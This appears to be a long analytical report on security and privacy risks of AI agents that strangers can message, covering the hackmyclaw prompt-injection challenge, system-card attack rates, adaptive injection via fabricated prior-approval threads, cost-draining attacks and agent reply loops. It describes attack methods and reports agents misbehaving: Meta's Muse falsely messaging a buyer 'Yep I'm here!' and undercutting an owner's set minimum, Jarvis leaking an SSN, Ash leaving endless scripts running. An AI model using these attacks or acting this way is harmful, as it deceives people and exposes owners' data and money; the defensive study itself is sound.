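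Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its protection was a fifteen-line prompt. The prompt told it never to reveal, quote or paraphrase the secrets. It also told Fiu not to change its own files, run code or send data elsewhere because of anything in an email. According to the challenge's own site, hackmyclaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026), Fiu could send email but had instructions not to without its owner's approval. An attacker therefore had to persuade it both to reply and to include the secret. By 26 February, sponsors had helped raise the prize to $1,000.

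The senders posed as Fiu's future self, as compliance auditors and as people responding to a security emergency. One claimed to be an OpenClaw administrator, and another sent 20 variations in four minutes. Several wrote in French, Spanish or Italian, since models may have had less safety training in languages other than English. The blunt attacks failed at once. Irarrázaval thought the fake support tickets and false claims of authority came closer, but they also failed.

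After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began to skip messages because they looked like more prompt injection, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. At around the 500th email, it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Emails congratulating it on reaching the top of Hacker News had helped it work this out. Fiu told one of the senders that the congratulations might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information.

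By 25 June, more than 2,000 people had sent over 6,000 emails without causing a leak, according to Irarrázaval's follow-up, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026). He had also found that processing emails in batches distorted the test, because Fiu handled later emails more cautiously if the first few were obvious attacks. He therefore changed the system to process each email in a fresh context. Model fees were higher than he had expected, but the challenge left him less worried about prompt injection.

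### How much zero successes in 4,000 attempts can show

If each email independently had the same probability *p* of extracting the secret, the probability that all 4,000 would fail is (1 − *p*)^4000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/4,000, or 0.075%. At any higher rate, Fiu would have had less than a 5% chance of resisting every email, so 0.075% is the 95% upper bound.

That is a low rate, but an attacker can try many times. At 0.075%, the probability that at least one of 1,000 further attempts would succeed is 1 − (1 − 0.00075)^1000, or about 53%. With the June total of 6,000 failures, the upper bound on the rate falls to 0.05% and the probability to about 39%. Both probabilities are upper bounds under the two assumptions, and the true rate could be far lower. Still, a public address may stay open for years, and software can write and send 1,000 emails cheaply.

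The assumptions were also too generous to Fiu. Some of the emails were congratulations rather than attacks, and Fiu dismissed others without properly considering them. The skipped emails failed to extract the secret, but they are weak evidence of how Fiu would have handled them on a quiet day among ordinary correspondence. Variations from the same sender are also hardly independent. If each sender's emails counted as a single attempt, there were 1,600 attempts in the first three days. The upper bound on the success rate would then be 0.19%, and at that rate, 1,000 further independent attempts would have about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once.

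Most of the attacks were also single messages. Since Fiu seldom replied, an attacker couldn't learn which part of a story had worked or build trust over a long exchange. Irarrázaval thinks an exchange of 20 emails is more dangerous than 20 separate attempts, and would have had Fiu answer everyone if he could have afforded it. Aditya needed a conversation like this to get the 124 records from Ash. Even a large number of failed single messages doesn't put an upper bound on the success rate of long conversations, because the two are different kinds of attempt.

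Fiu also had an unusually easy rule to follow. No stranger ever had a good reason to see the secrets, so a flat ban blocked no legitimate requests, and Fiu had no customers who would be harmed if it ignored their emails. The freight company's agent has to answer hauliers and change delivery dates for some of them. If it became as suspicious as Fiu did after 500 hostile emails, it would probably start ignoring legitimate ones.

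The challenge is nevertheless good evidence that a capable model with clear instructions can withstand the attacks most people would think of. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, takes it as a sign that the developers' training has made prompt injection much harder. He adds that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail, and still advises against using an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. Other agents have done much worse. A journalist at Android Authority asked his assistant to summarise his email, then wrote to it from an unfamiliar address and asked for bank details, which it sent within about a minute.

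### How well newer models resist

AI developers now publish figures on prompt injection in system cards, the documents that describe how a new model was tested. Some show how an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. The results below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The results for the two later Claude models come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and those for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models.

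| Model and test | Success of a single attack | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's test | | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | | 2.0% after 15 |
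| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in content | 3.77% | |

Opus 4.6, the model that protected Fiu's secret, withstood every attack in the coding test but failed most of the time when attackers had 200 attempts against it in a graphical interface. Additional safeguards reduced its failure rate there only to 57.1%. A good result in one setting, including hackmyclaw, is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do in another.

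For Opus 4.5, assuming that attempts are independent predicts the attacker's success rate fairly well over ten attempts but greatly overestimates it over 100. If every attempt had a separate 4.7% chance, the attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% of the time within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Probably some of the test situations were easy to attack and others were close to hopeless, so more attempts brought diminishing returns. An attacker who keeps writing to one well-defended agent may therefore do worse than the calculation for Fiu implies, but one who can write to thousands of agents has better prospects because he only needs some of them to be weak.

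Opus 5, released in July 2026, did much better than its predecessor. According to The Decoder's account of the system card, attacks on the model as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a fair sample of the attacks an agent might meet, the rule used for Fiu puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 2.3%. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time. The model was much weaker against instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files, which are the greater concern for an agent that handles strangers' mail. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe its test environments and aren't the probability of a breach in normal use.

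Outsiders can make the tests harder than a developer would alone. Gray Swan ran a large public competition in which contestants tried to inject instructions through material such as emails, documents and code. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported the results, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

Attacks that adapt to the agent still succeed far more often than the best system cards suggest. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in working imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, with an automated attacker that searched for weaknesses using over 200 strategies. About 25% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Code, the most robust agent tested. Against agents built with Google's development kit, 55.7% of third-party attacks succeeded.

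The agents were more vulnerable in email, chat and calendars than in payments and shopping, where they often ignored even obvious injections. One successful attack used a fabricated email thread implying that the user had already approved releasing confidential customer data. Some attacks tampered with the agent's tools or add-on skills, so those results don't carry over to a stranger with only an email address. These attacks worked more often than text placed in the agent's surroundings. The models in the study, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also predate Opus 5.

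### The argument that some attacks will always work

Attack success rates have fallen quickly, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that further training may not bring them close to zero for fully autonomous agents. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may be shared. They extend this theory to any action an agent might take. In their account, an attacker succeeds by making a false claim about one of these factors, such as who the sender is or whether someone consented, that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

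Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the world, such as whether the head of department really approved the refund.
2. The agent can verify some of these facts, but for others it has only someone's word.
3. An attacker can sometimes create a situation that looks exactly like a legitimate one to the agent, without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
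4. An agent that has the same information in two situations must act with the same probability in both.
5. Any policy that lets the agent act more often in the legitimate situation therefore also lets it act more often in the attack.

Formally, the agent's observation in a state of the world *w* is *O*(*w*) = (*z*(*w*), *u*(*w*)), where *z* is the verified evidence and *u* is everything unverified. The agent can't distinguish a legitimate state *w*₁ from an attack *w*₂ if *O*(*w*₁) = *O*(*w*₂). If it acts on this observation with probability *q*, the attack succeeds with probability *q* and the agent wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *q*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A more intelligent model can't reduce this total, because the information needed to tell the two states apart isn't in the observation.

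The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish that such a pair of situations always exists, since this depends on what the agent can check. If the refund agent can look up approvals in the accounting system, it can tell a false claim of approval from a true one. They reply that attackers can invent unlimited stories while each check covers only some of them, and they expect the problem to become more common as agents gain autonomy.

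This argument seems right for an agent that must decide alone and immediately. It is less worrying when the agent can ask its owner or call a known number, although each check gives up some of the autonomy that made the agent attractive. A human clerk who can't verify an approval has the same problem, and businesses have managed to employ clerks despite it.

### Testing the argument on email assistants

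Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested these ideas on an email assistant whose user had asked only for something like a summary. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to write an email that would make the assistant send a message anyway. It had the assistant's standing instructions and received feedback after each attempt. For each of 150 scenarios, it ran up to three separate series of 15 attempts.

The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original, untailored emails. Its first email was enough 61.4% of the time. Most often, it invented an earlier message in which the user granted permission, and quoted it in the email thread. The assistant, which was also Claude Sonnet 4.6, then treated the permission as the user's own words. With the original email, the same model had recognised the claim as a stranger's assertion and flagged it as prompt injection. The best emails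 also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

These rates probably differ from Fiu's perfect record partly because the tasks were very different. The assistant only had to send an email, a normal part of its work that its user might well have approved. Fiu had to disclose a secret it had been instructed never to reveal. The attacker in the experiment also received feedback, which the people writing to Fiu mostly lacked. A stranger will probably find it easier to get an agent to do something ordinary at the wrong time than something it should never do.

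Attacks that used only persuasion, such as warnings of what would happen if the assistant didn't act, rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their success rate reached 79% on GPT-5.2, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't treat this as a firm measurement because the attacker often broke its rules by inventing an agreement.

They also tested two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on pairs of business emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed the assistant had authority to act. Each filter's score was how often it would rate a random email with the claim as more suspicious than a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test is somewhat unfair, since Meta built them to detect injected commands and not false claims, but it shows that owners can't rely on them to catch this newer kind of attack.

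Some failures occurred without an attacker. In another experiment, a colleague's email combined a task the agent was allowed to do, such as updating a tracker, with a request to write to an outside contact, which the agent's principal hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the principal explicitly said that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. Such a rule is therefore worth stating explicitly, even if it seems obvious.

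Agents were also less likely to carry out a request that went beyond what the user had allowed if they had first handled legitimate requests from the same sender. The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out such requests fell from 29.9% to 7.0%, but for Gemini 3 Pro it fell only from 32.2% to 24.2%. An agent has no such history with a stranger who writes for the first time, and a patient stranger could create a misleading history by making harmless requests that gradually widen what the agent treats as normal.

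### Designing for attacks that succeed

OpenAI accepts that some manipulation will work and argues for designing agents so that successful manipulation does little damage. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived. Staff are expected to believe a few of them, so the employer's software limits how much any worker can pay out, whatever the customer says.

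One way to find weaknesses in an agent is to look for places where a source, which lets an attacker influence the agent, connects to a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. A stranger's email is a source, and sending data to an outside address is a sink. If ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a safeguard called Safe Url can show the user what would be sent and ask for confirmation, or block it.

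This answer is compatible with the impossibility argument, which concerns whether an agent can always tell a false story from a true one. A refund limit works even when the agent can't tell. But this answer is harder to apply to an agent with a public address than to a personal assistant, because much of the public agent's job is sending information to outsiders. The freight company can't have a person confirm every reply to a haulier, so it has to decide beforehand which facts its agent may give out.

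## What agents reveal and agree to in ordinary conversations

The freight company's agent can give away too much even if every haulier who writes to it is honest. A stranger can ask an agent a normal question and receive an address, a discount or an appointment that the owner never meant to offer. This may well happen more often than fraud, since most people who write to a seller or a company just want an answer.

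### The Muse keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Muse sold a keyboard for Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology. Robb had let Muse handle the enquiries as an experiment. When a buyer made an offer and asked for the address, Muse accepted the offer, gave him the address and arranged a pickup, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Robb later called the price a lowball.

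Late that night, Muse told Robb what had happened. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screenshot of its explanation. The buyer reached the building at around 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27, Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating. EconoTimes reported that the Guardian reviewed the messages and also put the wait at about 20 minutes.

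According to Robb, Muse described the false message as an auto-reply, took the blame and apologized to the buyer. Robb told it never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. He and the buyer eventually made amends. Robb lives in a building with security, and he told Grantham-Philips it could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at a more vulnerable person's house.

The buyer did nothing wrong by asking where to collect a keyboard he believed he had bought and then going there. Muse was also doing roughly what Meta had advertised. According to SecurityWeek, Meta promised in its launch post that Muse could "negotiate on their behalf".

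### What Robb had authorised

Robb and Meta at first seemed to disagree about the facts. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that Meta had investigated similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about this sale until the buyer was already there.

Both accounts fit what Robb learned later. When he first connected Muse to Marketplace, he chose "Allow Always" for messages, which covered a reply template containing his pickup address. Muse had therefore asked for permission once, at the beginning, but Robb had assumed it would still check with him before accepting an offer or inviting anyone over. Singleton later said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes. Robb says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

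Meta's finding may be correct, but it is little evidence of whether the controls were good. The permission applied to a whole channel, so it covered both confirming that a keyboard was still for sale and inviting a stranger to the seller's home. Meta describes separate checks for sending email and making purchases, so Muse might have needed Robb's approval to send the address by email, even though it gave the address out freely in a Marketplace chat.

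Asking the user about every message would be tiresome and might not be safer. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives worried that people asked to approve every small action would start approving without reading. So they designed Muse to require approval for more sensitive actions and to let lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them. This is a reasonable compromise, but arranging a visit to someone's home should count as sensitive, even if the seller has already typed the address into a template.

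Muse made another mistake that a clearer prompt wouldn't have prevented. It suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error without further comment. Robb had misunderstood what he was permitting in the keyboard sale, but this time he gave a clear instruction and the agent didn't follow it.

Such mistakes could become common because there are so many sales. When Meta introduced AI replies to buyers in March, it said that people in the United States and Canada post more than 3.5 million Marketplace listings a day (Meta, 2026). If agents handled 1% of these listings and caused an unwanted visit for one in every 1,000, there would be 35 unwanted visits a day. Both rates are hypothetical, since nobody has published real ones.

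### One address and three recipients

Robb's address wasn't a secret, and he had given it to Muse so that buyers could find him. Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, helps explain why sharing it was still a mistake. Under this theory, passing on information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared it, even when the information isn't secret.

Suppose Robb's agent has his address and three people ask for it. Each time, the agent would be sending the same information about the same person, but the recipient and the conditions for sharing would differ.

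| Who asks | When the address may pass | What the agent should give |
|---|---|---|
| A courier collecting a parcel | Robb has booked the collection, and the courier uses the address only for that | The full address, with the flat number |
| A confirmed buyer | Robb has agreed to the price and to a time | The street address, since they can meet in the lobby |
| Someone asking whether the keyboard is still for sale | Not yet | The neighbourhood, so that he can judge the journey |

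Whether an agent should share the address depends on the recipient, so labeling it simply private or public doesn't work. The courier needs it for directions, but the agent shouldn't send it to everyone who asks about the keyboard.

The keyboard buyer was only an enquirer until Muse accepted his offer, which made him a confirmed buyer. A rule that let Muse give the address only to confirmed buyers would therefore not have helped Robb if Muse could confirm buyers itself. The rule has to require something the agent can't do by itself, such as Robb's agreement to the visit.

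The theory doesn't specify the norms, and people differ about them. Some sellers put their full address in the listing and leave the item on the porch. An agent can guess what most people in a city would expect, but it can't determine what Robb wants unless he has told it, and he didn't realise he needed to.

### The Social Security number in the forwarded email

An agent can also recognise that information is sensitive and still hand it over. In case study 3 of their field study, Shapira and colleagues set up an agent called Jarvis to manage the mailbox of a fictional owner, Danny Varga. They planted private details in his ordinary correspondence, including an email about a shoe refund that contained his Social Security number and bank account number. During these preparations, Jarvis declined to send some of the information, so the researchers sent it manually.

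Aditya, who wasn't the owner, introduced himself to Jarvis with a made-up story about a project. He mentioned Danny, said his team would be emailing the agent, and asked for a list of all the emails from a 12-hour window, saying a deadline was close. Jarvis listed six. Aditya then asked for the text of each email and a summary, and Jarvis sent him the shoe correspondence with both numbers. When he asked it to check that the list was complete, it returned 18 conversations, one of which contained a personal secret about Natalie, another researcher.

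Jarvis had refused a direct request for "the SSN in the email", apparently because the wording sounded dangerous. A request for the email's text sounds routine, but in this case it would have released the same number. The latest message in the shoe correspondence was only a shop's confirmation that it was processing the request. The numbers were in Danny's earlier message, which Jarvis included to give Aditya context.

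Aditya's story was false, and the experiment tested one agent on one occasion. But he didn't ask for the numbers in the exchange that released them. A real colleague who asked Jarvis to catch him up on the morning's mail might well have received them too, without wanting them. An agent that checked only whether the sender was honest would have missed that nobody working on a project with Danny needed his bank details to discuss it.

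Natalie's secret is a further problem because she had no say in how Danny set up his agent. Veronica Rivera, a professor at Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to someone's inbox also reads what friends and family have sent, even if they never agreed to that. Danny can't reasonably tick a box to decide who learns a friend's secrets, the way he can with his own account number.

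### When an agent's promise binds its owner

By accepting the buyer's offer, Muse also made a commitment in Robb's name. The law in many places has long allowed software to do this. Under Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act of 2000, a person can form a contract with someone else's "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, has a similar rule, which applies even if no human reviewed what the program did. An owner therefore can't escape a deal just because he hadn't read the messages.

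Robb might argue instead that he never authorised this particular deal. When a human representative makes a deal, courts often look at what the outsider could reasonably believe, a doctrine called apparent authority. If a shop puts someone behind the till, a customer can usually rely on the price that person quotes, even if the manager has privately forbidden discounts. Software isn't a legal person, so the doctrine may not apply to it directly, but the same reasoning would favour the keyboard buyer, who saw an acceptance from Robb's account and had no way of knowing what Robb had told Muse.

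The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned a false statement about bereavement fares. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could book a flight at the normal price and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and it refused the refund. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

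The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. An owner can therefore owe compensation for what an agent says even if the agent hasn't agreed to a contract. "Yep I'm here!" was also false, and the keyboard buyer relied on it for another 11 minutes, but that loss is too small to be worth a claim. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts. It involved a business advising a customer, and a private seller may owe a buyer less care.

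Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.

Owners have some protection against absurd bargains. A buyer who knows that a price is a mistake generally can't insist on it, so an owner whose agent offered a new car for a dollar probably wouldn't have to sell it at that price. But when both sides use software, it can be hard to tell who knew what. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs made at about 250 times the market rate. It looked at what the programmer on the side that profited knew when he wrote the program, found that he hadn't known of any mistake, and upheld the trades.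 This test suits a program with fixed rules, but it is less clear whose knowledge would count if a language model worked out its own offer during the conversation.

Sellers often come down by $100, so a buyer offered a price that far below the seller's minimum would have no reason to suspect an error. An owner is therefore most likely to have to honour moderate mistakes.

### How agents bargain

A model made many such commitments in *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment by Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Customers persuaded it to issue many discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic's employees 25% off, although they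 made up nearly all of its customers. When one employee pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius also missed a chance to profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online. It only promised to keep the request in mind. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On 1 April, it said that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Like Muse in its message to the keyboard buyer, Claudius confidently promised to be physically present when it couldn't be.

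Many of these customers were AI researchers who enjoyed testing the shopkeeper, so ordinary shoppers would probably have cost it less. But the researchers often got discounts just by asking. Developers train models to be helpful, and a model that aims to satisfy each customer will tend to give away its owner's money.

A second phase with newer models, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went considerably better, and the shop largely stopped losing money. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before giving quotes. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but could meet them. Adding a manager agent, called Seymour Cash, helped less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents also favored a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price, until someone told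 them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

When agents bargain with each other, the quality of the deal can depend on who answers first. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a market simulated by Microsoft researchers, customers' agents looked for services such as restaurants and home repairs, and businesses' agents sent them proposals. The customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received instead of comparing several, which gave speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. The customers and businesses were invented, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Still, the result gives businesses a reason to let their agents reply instantly, without a person checking the offer.

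In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had Claude trade real possessions on behalf of 69 employees. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them without checking back. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. Those with the stronger model got better deals on average, but those with the weaker one didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Robb found out about his sale because a buyer was standing outside his building, but an owner whose agent accepts slightly too little each time may never notice the loss.

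## Running costs, flooding and reply loops

A stranger can cost an owner money without getting the agent to reveal or agree to anything. Sending an email is nearly free, but the owner pays model fees every time the agent is activated, and often pays for tool use and storage too. If the agent asks its owner about suspicious messages, as the agents in the field study did, the stranger also takes up the owner's time. Junk mail has always burdened its recipients too, but a person can throw away a letter after glancing at the envelope, while a model has to process an email's text before it can judge it worthless.

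### The bill for 4,000 emails

Nobody in the hackmyclaw challenge extracted the secret held by the agent, Fiu, but the first 4,000 emails cost $200 in model fees, or about five cents each, according to *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*. At that rate, 100,000 emails would cost $5,000. Most of Fiu's responses were a single line, so most of the money was probably spent on reading the emails.

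According to Irarrázaval, the totals had reached 6,000 emails and $500 by June, or about eight cents per email. The last 2,000 or so must therefore have cost around 15 cents each, three times as much as the earlier ones. Processing emails one at a time instead of in batches can raise the cost like this, because the model rereads its standing instructions for each one. At 15 cents each, 100,000 emails would cost $15,000.

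A freight company that receives 100 emails a day wouldn't notice a cost of $15. But strangers choose how many emails arrive, and sending more costs them almost nothing.

### Activation on arrival or on a timer

OpenClaw Lab's *Gmail PubSub* describes an OpenClaw configuration that starts a run as soon as each new Gmail message arrives. The sender gets a quick answer, but 1,000 emails cause 1,000 runs.

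OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeat runs the agent 48 times a day, even when no emails arrive. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* estimates that each run uses about 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history, or 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. With full history, that comes to 4.8 million tokens a day. If the model costs $5 per million tokens read, a day without emails would cost $24, as much as 480 of Fiu's early emails, before any discount for text the provider has recently processed. With fresh sessions, it would cost between 50 cents and $1.20. The owner can also choose a cheaper model for heartbeats or restrict them to working hours.

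A timer limits how often the model starts, but not how much it reads each time. The organiser of hackmyclaw cut Fiu's email checks from hourly to every three hours to save money. About 1,300 emails arrived per day in the first three days, so roughly 170 would have been waiting at each three-hourly check. An owner who uses a timer should also limit how many messages each run takes, and accept that some will wait for the next run.

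### Messages that make the model work harder

Fiu's emails were mostly just text. A 100-page attachment might contain 60,000 tokens, which at $5 per million would cost 30 cents to read once. The model usually reads the attachment more than once, because each time the model uses a tool, the program resends the whole conversation along with the result.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. If the starting text has *P* tokens and each call to the model adds *T* more, then *N* calls read a total of

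*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

tokens. With 5,000 tokens of starting text and 500 added each time, 20 calls read 195,000 tokens and cost about $1. Two hundred calls read almost 11 million and cost about $55, so ten times as many calls cost 56 times as much. The same arithmetic applies to an email conversation that the agent keeps in its context. The stranger's tenth message costs no more to send than the first, but it costs the owner more to read.

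A short message can therefore be expensive if it arrives in a long conversation. SoluTerminal, a small company that runs many coding agents, reports in *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (2026) that 57% of its Claude spending in one week of November went on turns that began with a message from another agent. These turns had a median context of about 500,000 tokens. The company measured spending in weighted tokens, not dollars, and the messages came from its own agents, but a stranger's one-line email would be just as expensive in a context of that size.

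Strangers can also make a model think for longer. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) planted puzzles in text that a model would read while answering someone's question. The model worked on the puzzle and then answered the question correctly, so the user saw nothing wrong. Across three early reasoning models, a Sudoku puzzle took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the problems that are hardest for people weren't always the most expensive. At $25 per million tokens generated, the Sudoku would cost 53 cents, about ten times as much as one of Fiu's early emails. At $270 per million, the price the paper gives for GPT-5.5 Pro, it would cost $5.69.

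Other attacks work through the agent's tools. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a malicious OpenClaw skill, an add-on with instructions for a task, that made the agent write out long sequences of numbers, supposedly as a security check, before it could fetch the news. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a malicious tool server to draw agents into long chains of tool calls. Zhang and colleagues tampered with the results of a tool the owner had already approved.

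| Research | What the attacker controls | Largest or typical increase |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Text the model reads | 12 to 46 times the reasoning tokens on three sets of questions, and up to 17 times for coding agents |
| Dong and colleagues | A skill the owner installs | 2.7 to 16.4 times the tokens read, depending on the model and settings |
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server | Up to 658 times the cost of a query |
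| Zhang and colleagues | The results of an approved tool | Up to 14,293 times the tokens in the session's first call |

These multiples aren't comparable because each study divides by something different. Despite the figure of 14,293, the most expensive attack session that Zhang and colleagues priced cost only $3.40, compared with at most 2.5 cents for a harmless one. Kumar and colleagues' method is the easiest for a stranger with only an email address to use. But if the agent opens a link he sends, he also controls what the browser returns, which puts him in nearly the same position as Zhang's attacker.

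### What runs out before the money

Google suspended Irarrázaval's account during the challenge because the flood of emails from strangers and Fiu's rapid requests to Google's systems set off its fraud detection. Getting the account back took three days. If the freight company's staff used the same account for their own email, losing it for three days could easily cost more than the model fees. Fiu also ran into rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can make in a given time.

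Storage can run out sooner still. In case study 5, Shapira and colleagues brought down a mail server with about ten emails. Natalie first asked the agents Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her. Each started a file about her and added to it with every exchange. She then sent the emails one after another, each with an attachment of about 10 MB, until the owner, Andy, confirmed that the server had stopped working. The agents hadn't warned him that they were storing so much data. The attachments came to only about 100 MB, while each agent had a 20 GB disk, so the mail service was the weak point. A larger mailbox would have taken longer to fill, but a limit on attachments from unknown senders would be cheaper and more reliable.

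A flood also delays genuine messages. If an agent needs 30 seconds per email and handles them in order, 100,000 emails will keep it busy for almost 35 days, and a haulier who writes on the first afternoon to move his delivery to Friday may wait a month for a reply. Running many copies of the model in parallel would shorten the wait but spend the money faster.

### Four attempts to start a loop

Once agents answer each other, an outsider doesn't have to keep sending messages. Shapira and colleagues began studying this after a false alarm. Two agents appeared to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down. It turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages. In case study 4, the researchers tried to produce a real loop on Discord.

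The researchers first asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. They then asked it to record the time of each check in a file and to monitor that file too. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and said the setup was complete. When a researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a bigger version.

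In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second Flux and began publishing its source code so that it could compare itself with the other agent. After about six minutes, Flux realized its mistake and ended the conversation.

The fourth attempt worked. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled job that would keep checking for messages from Ash indefinitely.

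The loop was cheap, since 60,000 tokens would cost 30 cents at $5 per million. That is fewer tokens than OpenClaw's estimate for a single heartbeat with full history. The researcher had also practically ordered a loop by requiring a question in every reply. It is more worrying that a person who didn't own the agents could start open-ended work on the owner's machines, and that neither agent set a stopping point.

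Loops also happen by accident. In September 2024, an agent from Gorgias, which sells customer-service software, answered its own messages for about two and a half hours, according to the company's *AI Agent loop answer* (2024). Ada, another customer-service company, found that its email agents were replying to out-of-office notices, confirmations and advertisements, sometimes in infinite loops. *Auto-reply detection* (Algor and Belyea, 2026) describes how Ada used a language model to recognise such messages.

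### When a loop ends by itself

Whether an exchange dies out depends on how many further messages each message draws. Call the average *r*. One message draws *r* replies, those draw *r*² more, and so on, so the expected total, including the first message, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

when *r* is below 1. If half of all messages get a reply, one message leads to a total of two on average. At *r* = 0.9 the total is 10, and at *r* = 0.99 it is 100. When *r* reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Ash and Flux had instructions to answer every message with one of their own, which made *r* exactly 1.

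Small changes therefore matter most when *r* is already close to 1. Polite agents can bring *r* close to 1 without any attack, because a thank-you prompts a "you're welcome", which prompts an offer of further help.

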